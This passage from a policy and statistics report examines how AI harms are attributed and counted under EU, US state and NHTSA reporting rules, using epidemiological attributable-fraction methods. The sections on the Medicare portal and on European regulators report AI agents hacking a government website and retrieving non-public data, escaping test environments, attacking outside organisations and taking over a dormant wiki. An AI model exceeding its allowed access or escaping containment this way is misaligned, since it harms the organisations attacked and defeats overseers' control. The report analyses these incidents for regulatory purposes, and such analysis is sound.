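Article 55 imposes a second duty, which is not in doubt. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. A serious incident is defined the same way, but the draft guidance expressly does not cover this duty. The Commission published a separate form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

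### "Materially contribute" in three American states

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model "will materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.

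SB 53 does not define "materially". A court would probably read it much like the Minnesota court's "material or substantial element", so a model could contribute materially to a harm that would have happened anyway. In the hospital case, the chatbot's program was enough by itself to wipe the records, so its contribution would very likely be material. Under a strict reading of the EU's draft test, however, the program would not be a cause.

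California's definition also excludes risks from publicly accessible information, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If a terrorist asks a chatbot for a recipe that is also in a library book, the chatbot's answer does not count, even if he never opened the book. This restores part of the but-for test, because it compares the model with sources people could have used instead. The idea of marginal risk is based on the same comparison.

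Another exclusion covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little to the definition, which already requires a material contribution. Its main effect is to rule out counting a harm as the model's just because the model was involved. For example, if a criminal's toolkit contains a language model that only translates the menus, the toolkit's damage does not count as the model's.

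New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same wording in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition of catastrophic risk in Illinois's SB 315 "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* shows that New York's amended RAISE Act has the same exclusions for public information and combined software.

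In all three states, whether a person's involvement breaks the link between the model and the harm depends on what that person does. A catastrophic risk must involve the model doing one of a few listed things. One is giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Somebody still has to build and release the weapon, but that person's free and deliberate act does not break the link to the model. Another is committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a fraudster directs a voice-cloning tool, the fraud therefore falls outside this category, whatever the tool contributed and however much money he stole.

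An earlier version of New York's bill expressly addressed harm done by another person, counting it only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that standard as narrower than California's. It was narrower for weapons, because a developer could have argued that a terrorist attack is not a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. For crimes it may have been broader, since fraudsters' use of voice cloning is easy to foresee.

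Developers must also report some incidents to which the 50-person threshold doesn't apply. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists a loss of control that "causes death or bodily injury", and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In New York, developers must report unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) if it "results in death or bodily injury". If state courts followed the reasoning in *Burrage*, "results in" would require but-for causation, while "materially contribute" in the same law would not.

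### Counting by the clock

The US road safety agency NHTSA avoids these arguments for vehicles with automated driving. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. The automation must have been engaged at impact or within the 30 seconds before it, but nobody has to show that it did anything wrong. For example, a crash in which another driver rear-ends the automated car while it waits at a red light is reportable if the damage is serious enough.

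The window also covers crashes in which a human intervenes shortly before impact. Suppose a driver sees that the car is heading for a barrier, takes the wheel ten seconds before impact and fails to avoid it. The order requires the company to report the crash, even though lawyers applying a strict causal test could argue at length about whether the driver or the system caused it.

Any reporting window is partly arbitrary. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 900 metres in 30 seconds, and many things unrelated to the automation can go wrong over that distance. But a rule that counted only crashes with the system still on at impact would miss some of the most relevant ones. In 2022, NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which cars using Tesla's Autopilot system hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first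 impact.

In its safety reports, Tesla counts crashes in which Autopilot was active within five seconds before impact. In a hypothetical set of 100 crashes, the system was still on at impact in 50, had switched off within the last five seconds in 30, and had switched off between five and 30 seconds before impact in 20. Under a rule with no window, 50 of these crashes would be counted, compared with 80 under Tesla's rule and all 100 under NHTSA's 30-second rule. Readers who compare crash rates therefore need to know the window as well as the miles driven.

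NHTSA kept the 30-second window when it amended the order in 2025, but reduced what companies have to report. The Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says companies no longer have to report minor crashes of fully automated vehicles that cause less than $1,000 in property damage. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes went from one day to five. The changes took effect on 16 June 2025, so a fall in reported minor crashes after that date is not evidence that the vehicles became safer.

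A time rule needs a reliable record of when the system was on. Cars keep such records, but companies have still made mistakes with them. NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported driver-assistance systems as full automation, and others did the reverse. For a phone fraud, the authorities would usually have no record of when the system was on.

### The same frauds under reporting law

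| Rule | What connects the AI to the harm | A person who acts in between |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the draft guidance | But for the incident, this harm would probably not have occurred | Allowed if the person relied on the system or misused it foreseeably |
| California, New York and Illinois | The model materially contributed | Allowed for weapons, but not for crimes a human meaningfully supervised |
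| NHTSA's crash order | The automation was on within 30 seconds of impact | Makes no difference |

In the invented country, none of the 300 frauds that involved AI would have to be reported under the three American laws. Each fraud cost 100,000, far below the threshold, and human criminals were in charge. Even if a single gang had committed all 300 and a court treated them as one incident, the total loss would be 30 million, still below the threshold.

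The EU's duty for high-risk systems would probably not cover them either, because a voice cloner or a chatbot is not high-risk merely because a criminal can use it. The duty also does not cover the banks' detection systems, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

Under a rule like NHTSA's, the count would be between zero and 300, depending on the time window. If a fraud counted only when AI was running within 30 seconds of the payment, one that used a live voice clone would qualify, but one that used an AI-written email from the previous week would not. The rule could therefore count a fraud that would have succeeded without AI and miss one that would have failed without it.

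### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then hacked the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

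Causation is unusually clear in this case. A person gave the agent its task, but no human acted between the agent and the break-in, so the AI caused the breach under almost any causal test. It was harder to decide what type of event the breach was.

OpenAI reported the breach as a cybersecurity matter. Its security team had documented it internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent.

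The AI Safety Institute might have heard about the incident sooner under a different label, but the label doesn't explain the whole delay. The National Office of Cyber Security, which would have expected to hear about a cyber incident, also waited nine days. The longest part of the delay came before OpenAI told anyone in the government.

The event probably did not have to be reported as a privacy breach. Australian privacy law requires notification when somebody gains unauthorised access to personal information and serious harm is likely to result. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to personal information or patient-level records. On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese likewise said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He also presented the breach as an AI incident,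 saying that an "artificial intelligence agent has infiltrated an Australian Government website".

Australia had no dedicated AI safety law under which to report the breach, and the government now plans one for 2027. Even if the laws described above had applied, they would probably not have required a report, because the harm was too limited. Nobody died or was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and no account describes an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Certainty about the AI's role would not have changed this. NHTSA's approach would have covered the breach if the regulator had set a low enough threshold for damage, since the agent was running throughout.

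### European regulators and the agents

European regulators have focused on other break-ins. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on a Euronews report, says the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

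*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

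OpenAI has also reported an event that the law may not have covered, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that this does not obviously amount to any of the four harms in the Act's definition. One reason to file anyway is that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed. Companies that report doubtful cases will have more incidents on record than companies that read the definition narrowly.

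The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act applies to incidents during testing. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the break-ins because they happened before the models were released. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the exemption applies, a company could have to report a doctor's mistake that its AI indirectly caused, but not a break-in that its own agent carried out during a test.

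## Measuring the harm that would not have happened without AI

An incident database or a reporting law requires a yes or no decision on whether to attribute each event to AI. Epidemiologists often cannot tell whether smoking caused a particular case of lung cancer, because a smoker's cancer can look much like a nonsmoker's. Instead, they estimate how many cases would not have occurred if nobody had smoked. The same method can measure AI's share of a kind of harm even when nobody knows which cases AI caused.

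### From two risks to a share of the harm

Suppose scammers use cloned voices in one region of a country. In a year, 15 of every 1,000 people there lose money to phone scams, and without the clones 10 would have. Call the actual risk R1 and the risk without AI R0. The excess risk is R1 − R0, or 5 in 1,000. Dividing it by the actual risk gives the *attributable fraction*, the share of the harm that would not have happened without AI:

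(R1 − R0)/R1 = (15 − 10)/15 = 1/3

Epidemiologists often use the relative risk, RR = R1/R0, which is 1.5 here. The attributable fraction is then (RR − 1)/RR, the formula Blincoe and colleagues applied to drivers who had been drinking.

So far the fraction covers only the region with the cloned voices. To get a figure for the whole country we also need p, the proportion of its people who live in that region. The country's average risk is pR1 + (1 − p)R0, which is the same as R0 + p(R1 − R0). The second term is the excess. Dividing it by the total, and then dividing top and bottom by R0, gives a formula named after the epidemiologist Morton Levin:

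p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1))

Levin proposed attributable risk in 1953 for cancer research, according to *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution*.

If 30 percent of the people live in the affected region, p is 0.3 and the formula gives 0.15/1.15, or about 13 percent. In a country of 100,000 people, 450 of the 30,000 in the region lose money, as do 700 of the other 70,000, for a total of 1,150 victims. Without AI there would have been 1,000, so the excess is 150, or the same 13 percent of the total. If every scammer in the region used a clone, an involvement rule would attribute all 450 of the region's cases to AI, or 39 percent of the national total.

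*Update of the fractions of cardiovascular diseases and mental disorders* used Levin's formula to estimate how much of these illnesses in 35 European countries was due to conditions such as stress at work. It assumed the same relative risks everywhere, so its estimates differed between countries only because the share of workers exposed differed. AI's share of fraud could also grow through exposure alone. If scammers with clones reached 90 percent of the population, the share would rise from 13 to 31 percent, even if the clones became no more convincing.

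In the formula, p is the share of people who were exposed, which is easy to confuse with the share of frauds that used AI. In the invented country from the first section, fraudsters used AI in 300 of 1,000 frauds, but using that 30 percent as p would give the wrong answer.

Climate scientists use the basic formula for single extreme events. They estimate how likely a heatwave is in today's climate and how likely it would be without human emissions, and if warming has tripled the probability, they attribute two thirds of the risk to it. They can't observe a present-day climate without human emissions, so they have to simulate one to estimate R0. For fraud, a researcher could compare criminals who use AI with criminals who don't. But the formula is only valid if the two groups are alike in every other respect, and the first fraudsters to adopt AI may have been the most skilled, who would have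 stolen more even without it.

One case can have several causes, so attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from a fraction of 13 percent that AI had nothing to do with the other 87 percent, or that something else explains it. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes this mistake in research on breast cancer. The major known risk factors have an attributable fraction of about 25 percent, and some people have concluded that the causes of the other 75 percent are unknown.

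### Gross and net harm

For the invented country, we can find the excess harm by subtraction. The amounts are in millions.

| Frauds | Actual loss | Loss without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 in which the fraudster did not use AI | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 180 that would have gone the same way | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 60 that AI made twice as large | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 that would not have happened | 6 | 0 | 6 |
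| 100 that the banks' AI stopped | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Total | 100 | 101 | −1 |

The fraudsters' use of AI caused 9 million in excess harm: 6 million from frauds that would not have happened without it and 3 million from frauds that would have been smaller. This is the *gross* figure, compared with 6 million under the strict but-for test and 12 million under the AI Incident Database's test.

The banks' detection systems prevented 10 million in losses. Subtracting that from the gross harm gives a *net* effect of minus 1 million, meaning that without any AI, the country would have lost 101 million to fraud instead of 100 million.

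Which figure to use depends on the question. A minister considering restrictions on voice-cloning software needs the gross figure, because the restrictions would leave the banks' systems running and save at most 9 million. An economist who wants to know whether AI has made the country's fraud problem better or worse overall needs the net figure. The net figure does not excuse a company that sells cloning tools to criminals, since the banks would have prevented the same 10 million without its product. It is also little comfort to the victims, since the banks mostly protected other people.

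The subtraction assumes that fraudsters would have attempted all 100 of the stopped frauds without AI. If 40 of them were possible only because the fraudsters had AI, nobody would have attempted those 40 without it, so removing the banks' systems would bring back only 60 frauds and 6 million in losses. The total without AI would then be 97 million, and AI's net effect would be a harm of 3 million. Whether AI has helped or hurt on balance can therefore depend on facts about attempted crimes that caused no losses.

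### Choosing the world to compare with

"Without AI" can mean several things. Suppose last year's slightly less convincing voice cloners would have produced 7 million of the 9 million in excess losses. Compared with a world that had last year's AI, this year's excess is 2 million. Suppose also that the fraudsters can choose among five equally good products. If one disappeared, they would switch to another and steal the same amount, so the excess from that one product is zero. The excess harm from the same crimes can therefore be 9 million, 2 million or zero, and each figure is correct for its baseline.

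A world without AI is a suitable baseline for measuring what AI has done so far. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this baseline for scenarios that range from phishing to espionage. It estimates the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI and the risk when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. The second estimate corresponds to setting p to 1 in Levin's formula. If only some attackers have adopted AI, the harm it causes today is smaller than the difference between the two estimates.

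To estimate the risk without AI (R0), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies heavily on how often such events happened in the past, along with case studies and expert review. This evidence gets weaker with time because banks, passwords and policing change too. Before long, comparing current harm with the last years in which few criminals used AI will mix the effect of AI with everything else that changed. According to the paper, its method applies differently to AI systems that escape human control, because there is no baseline for such an event. If only AI could have caused the harm, R0 is zero and the attributable fraction is 100 percent.

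Criminals also change their behaviour when they lose a tool. In the invented example, 60 frauds would not have happened without AI. But a fraudster who cannot clone the grandson's voice may run an ordinary investment scam on somebody else instead. If 20 of the 60 fraudsters would have done that and taken the same 100,000 each, the country's excess loss falls from 9 million to 7 million, even though all 60 grandmothers would have kept their money without AI. A case-by-case count can therefore overstate how much AI added to the country's total fraud, even if it is right about every victim.

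### Harm that would have happened later

AI sometimes changes when a harm happens but not whether it happens. Suppose a gang working through a list of victims by hand would defraud a grandmother in September. With AI, the gang works faster and defrauds her in March. Comparing the year's total harm with the total expected without AI would show no excess from this fraud, even though AI caused her to lose her money six months earlier.

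In 1988 the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished two kinds of case that people tend to confuse. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains the difference. In an *excess case*, the disease would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. In an *etiologic case*, the exposure contributed to the disease occurring when it did, even if something else would have caused it later. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but the reverse does not hold. Over the full year, the grandmother's loss is an etiologic case but not an excess case. If the study ended in June, it would be both.

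The usual formulas estimate the share of excess cases. *Causal models in epidemiology* warns that they therefore generally understate, by an unknown amount, the share of cases in which the exposure played a causal part. Its example is a workplace substance that may bring on asthma in people who would have developed it eventually. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* adds that the two shares can differ greatly.

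The same uncertainty applies to the invented country. AI made no difference to the final loss in 180 of the frauds, but in some of them the victim may have believed an email written by AI when one written by a person would also have worked. If so, AI was part of how those crimes happened, much as it was under Wright's test for overdetermined harm. The money lost in frauds where AI played a causal part could be anything up to the full 30 million counted under the involvement rule, and we can't narrow that range by knowing that the excess is 9 million.

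Some harm that AI seems only to speed up would also never have happened without it, because defenders would have fixed the weakness first. A hacker might use AI in January to find a flaw in a hospital's software that they would have found alone in June. If the flaw would still have been there in June, AI only brought the break-in forward. But if the software company would have fixed it in March, the break-in would not have happened without AI. The faster defenders fix flaws, the more of the harm that AI speeds up is excess harm.

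### Marginal risk

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before it has hurt anybody, so they can't count victims. Many of them instead estimate *marginal risk*, the harm they expect a release to add beyond what existing tools already make possible.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues based the framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) on this idea. The debate then was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. An assessor using the framework identifies a threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and then looks for evidence of what open models add. The assessor also considers how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found that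 existing research was not enough to establish how much risk open models added.

Developers' safety rules now include this idea. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends testing an open-weight model against existing tools and closed models. The framework treats the added risk as minimal if the model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. It recommends the most intensive testing and an outside audit for a model that exceeds the best closed models, and only light checks for one well below them. But most current evaluations do not make this comparison systematically, according to the framework.

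A fair comparison has to consider what criminals can get out of each model. Suppose an open model and a closed one score the same on a test of biology knowledge, but the closed one refuses dangerous requests and its developer can ban users. Anyone with modest skills can remove the open model's refusals, so releasing it adds risk despite the equal scores. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to assess an open model after a determined attacker has modified it.

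Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a comparison with the AI available at a fixed date. One of its thresholds concerns AI that lets a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons when the team would "otherwise" have had to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. As an example of "otherwise", a footnote describes a world in which the team has only the best AI models of 2023. A model could therefore cross the threshold even if it were no better than its competitors.

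### What trials with novices have found

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is to randomly give some people AI and others only existing tools, then compare what each group manages to do. Safety researchers call the difference *uplift*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids that word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Random assignment prevents the bias that arises when skilled fraudsters adopt AI first and their skill is mistaken for an effect of AI.

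*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. They randomly gave 77 participants access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, and participants got no human guidance apart from safety training and a short lesson in using AI.

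Four people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. By the central estimate, AI was responsible for about 30 percent of the successes in the group that had it (the attributable fraction). At the top of the range the fraction would be 62 percent, and at the bottom AI would have made success less likely. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

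*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on sets of questions and programming tasks done at a computer. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The review compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A biological attack requires both, so neither result alone measures how much AI adds to the danger.

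*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unreleased model by asking 527 non-experts to plan attacks on paper. Some had the model and others had an ordinary search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool the writer had. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, equalled at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they used it to revise an old one. The study found material uplift for radiological weapons but not in biology. After the developers added safeguards, a repeat test found no material uplift for radiological weapons.

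In every field, including the ones without material uplift, experts nevertheless rated some of the model's instructions as good as an experienced teacher's. A model can give excellent advice and still add little if people do about as well without it or cannot use the advice, so testing a model's ability is different from testing its marginal risk. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

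AI companies often rely on tests of a model's ability because they take days instead of months. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about their own specialties, according to a note by one of the organisers of the laboratory trial, published by METR (2026). The trial began a few months later and found no clear benefit for novices who had access to models of that generation.

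One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can only learn by doing it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another in the participants' conversations and notebooks. The models often gave wrong advice on a step that required no manual skill, and many participants followed it. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial's result describes the AI of mid-2025, and a repeat with current models could well find a larger effect.

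### A forecast of epidemic risk

Nobody can run a trial of how AI affects the number of epidemics, so in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports their estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

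Treating these as R0 and R1 gives an attributable fraction of (1.5 − 0.3)/1.5, or 80 percent, but the forecasts do not support attributing that much of the risk to AI. The 0.3 percent forecast was for the real 2028, with whatever AI the experts expected by then, so it does not measure the risk without AI. The 1.5 percent forecast was for a world in which AI passes the test, and the experts may also have imagined progress in other parts of biotechnology in that world. They were not asked how much of the rise AI would cause.

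Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that o3 had done so by April 2025. Because the condition had already been met, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5 percent.

Later forecasts were much lower. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about the laboratory trial before its results were known. Their median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent, even though the survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The earlier forecasts came from different people, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that when AI passes a test, experts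 raise their estimates less than they said they would.

These forecasters had expected 27 percent of the novices with AI to finish the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those without it. When 65 of them answered again after learning the results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell to 0.2 percent. They put the risk at 0.7 percent if a hypothetical future trial showed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double the risk, presumably because a weapon requires much more than laboratory skill.

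How much risk AI adds also depends on society's defences. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI ability but strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate dropped to 0.4 percent. The excess over the 0.3 percent baseline therefore fell from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points.

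### Many small additions

The main objection to judging each model by its marginal risk is that small increases from many releases can add up to a large one. Suppose every new model raises the risk of some disaster by 5 percent over the models before it, and each developer considers that acceptable. After 15 releases the risk has more than doubled, although no assessor saw an increase above 5 percent. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can compound like this.

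The problem is worse when models are interchangeable. Each of the five voice cloners in the invented country has a marginal risk of zero, because fraudsters would switch to another if it were unavailable. All five companies can truthfully report that their product adds no losses, even though the five products together cause 9 million in losses.

Defenders of marginal risk can answer that it is still the right measure for a single company deciding whether to release a product. If withholding the product would prevent no fraud, it would only hurt honest customers. Anthropic changed its policy in 2026 for a related reason. Earlier versions committed it to reduce the absolute risk of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that a careful developer that paused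 alone could leave AI development to less careful ones. This may be true for each company, but every company can make the same argument, so it cannot show that the total risk is acceptable.

A fixed baseline, such as the AI of 2023, prevents the slow drift because researchers assess the fifteenth model on the whole increase since then. But this baseline gets harder to observe every year. To create a group without AI, Hong and colleagues had to block it on the participants' laptops and on the network, and four of the 76 people in that group still reported using it occasionally. Researchers will find it harder to recruit people whose habits AI has not already changed, and they will have to guess more of the baseline.

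The other reply is to assess the total risk directly. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) has published Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models together. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the aim of these reports is to be candid about the overall risk, including when a model is dangerous but adds little to what competitors already offer. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities calls for a different release threshold.

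A report on one company's models would still miss the harm from the five voice cloners if it measured only what that company adds to the market. If the baseline is instead fixed at a time before any of them existed, each product alone would be enough to cause the full 9 million in losses. The five companies' figures would then add up to 45 million, five times the losses that AI caused.

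## Double counting and ways to divide one harm among several causes

Each of the five companies' figures is correct for its baseline, but their total is wrong. People can inflate a total of AI harm by recording the same event twice, adding two lists that contain the same loss, or adding attributable fractions as if they were non-overlapping shares of a whole. Each mistake needs a different remedy.

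### The same event and the same money

Adding the cryptocurrency losses in four entries from the OECD's incident monitor would give about $3.1 billion, but would count the theft from Zerion twice and almost certainly the theft from Drift Protocol as well. *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026) recorded the small Zerion theft in April 2026. Eight days later, *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) covered it again, together with thefts from Drift and Kelp DAO, and gave a total of more than $600 million. The $285 million Drift theft also appears in an earlier entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* (2026), which puts losses over the past year at more than $1.4 billion. In May, *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* (2026) gave another annual figure, more than $1.1 billion,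 for financial services that run on blockchains.

Editors can remove duplicates like these by comparing dates, victims and amounts. That doesn't help when two lists overlap but neither contains duplicates. In the invented country, the crime yearbook shows 100 million lost to fraud. An AI register that follows the involvement rule shows 30 million. Someone who adds "fraud" and "AI" in a table of national harms gets 130 million, but the victims lost only 100 million, because every fraud in the AI register is also in the yearbook.

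A stricter counting rule reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the register listed only the 9 million in excess harm, the sum would still be too high, at 109 million. Whoever adds the lists needs to know the overlap and subtract it (100 + 30 − 30 = 100). Real lists overlap only partly, because an AI register also contains car crashes and wrong diagnoses. Unless the register's editors publish how much of each entry appears elsewhere, a reader with totals of 100 million and 30 million knows only that the true figure is between 100 and 130 million.

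The same loss can also be counted twice when one party reimburses another. If a bank refunds a defrauded grandmother, her answer in a crime survey and the bank's accounts may both show a loss of 100,000.

### Why the shares can exceed 100 percent

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's model in *Causes* (1976) explains why attributable fractions aren't separate shares of a whole. A *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions that together make an outcome inevitable. "Minimal" means that if any condition is missing, that set no longer produces the outcome. Each condition is a *component cause*. The idea is close to Wright's legal test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set.

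One of the 60 invented frauds that would not have happened without AI might have involved a criminal, a cloned voice, a grandmother who believed it and a bank that let the payment through. If any one of these had been missing, she would have kept her money. Each component therefore has an attributable fraction of 100 percent for this fraud, and the four add up to 400 percent. Including the telephone network raises the total to 500 percent. The sum has no upper limit because it depends on how many components people list.

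Rothman and Sander Greenland gave a medical example in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005). Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that damages the brain, but only if a child with the genetic fault also eats normal amounts of phenylalanine, which is in most protein. A diet low in phenylalanine prevents the damage. All of the damage is therefore attributable to the gene, and all of it is also attributable to the normal diet. If doctors split it evenly between the two, they would wrongly conclude that changing the diet could prevent only half.

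To find how much harm several causes account for together, researchers estimate how much would remain if all of them were gone. For independent causes, where PAF is each one's attributable fraction in the whole population, the joint fraction is:

1 − (1 − PAF₁)(1 − PAF₂) … (1 − PAFₙ)

Suppose that in another country AI accounts for 40 percent of frauds and weak checks at banks account for 30 percent. Removing AI would leave 60 of every 100 frauds. Better checks would prevent 30 percent of those, or 18, leaving 42. The joint fraction is therefore 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58 percent. Adding 40 and 30 gives 70 percent, which double-counts the 12 frauds that needed both AI and weak checks.

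Independence is a strong assumption because it requires that fraudsters with AI are no more likely than others to target badly protected banks, and that AI multiplies the risk by the same factor at every bank. If fraudsters with AI seek out these banks, more frauds may depend on both conditions. In the extreme case, every fraud that depends on weak checks also depends on AI, and the joint fraction is only 40 percent.

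Attributable fractions can also add up to too little. In the hospital example, two attackers wiped the same records at the same moment. Removing either attacker's program alone would have saved nothing, so each program has an attributable fraction of zero. Removing both would have saved all the records, so their joint fraction is 100 percent. A table listing each program separately would show no harm from either.

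### Two tables for the same deaths

Health statisticians have dealt with these problems for decades. In *On the Comparable Quantification of Health Risks* (1999), Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, who led the early work on the Global Burden of Disease study, contrasted two methods. *Categorical attribution* uses a set of rules to assign each death to exactly one category. The totals add up to the number of people who died, but they don't show the deaths that one cause on the list brings about through another. *Counterfactual analysis* compares the actual number of deaths with the number expected if people's exposure to something, such as tobacco, had been different. Its totals include these indirect deaths, but need not add up to the number of people who died.

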